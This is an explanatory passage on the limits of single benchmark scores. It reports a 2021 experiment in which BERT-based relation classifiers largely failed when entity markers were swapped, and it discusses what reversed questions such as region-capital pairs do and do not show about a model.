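An older experiment shows how much a single score can leave out. In *Do Models Learn the Directionality of Relations*, Lyu, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-based classifiers to identify the relation between two marked entities in a sentence, including its direction. They then swapped the markers, so the correct answer became the converse relation.

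| Classifier | Score on the original test | Score with markers swapped | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-C, base | 81.3% | 7.7% | 3.3% |
| EM-ES, base | 86.5% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| R-BERT, base | 86.8% | 46.4% | 42.3% |
| R-BERT, large | 89.1% | 62.1% | 59.2% |

The classifiers' scores on the original sentences differ by less than 8 points, but the share of examples they get right both before and after the swap ranges from 3% to 59%. The weakest classifier gave the same answer after the swap for 79% of the examples it had originally got right. It had learned to recognise the kind of relation from the sentence while largely ignoring which entity was which. Training on both versions of each sentence improved the classifiers' handling of direction, so they could learn the distinction when the training data required it.

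A high score on questions such as "What is the capital of Lombardy?" shows only that a model can usually name a region's capital when given the region. The model may still be unable to name the region when given the city, or its two answers may disagree. The score also doesn't measure reasoning, since the model may have memorised every answer. A low score on the reverse questions doesn't by itself show poor reasoning, because the same model might answer them all correctly with the facts in its prompt.
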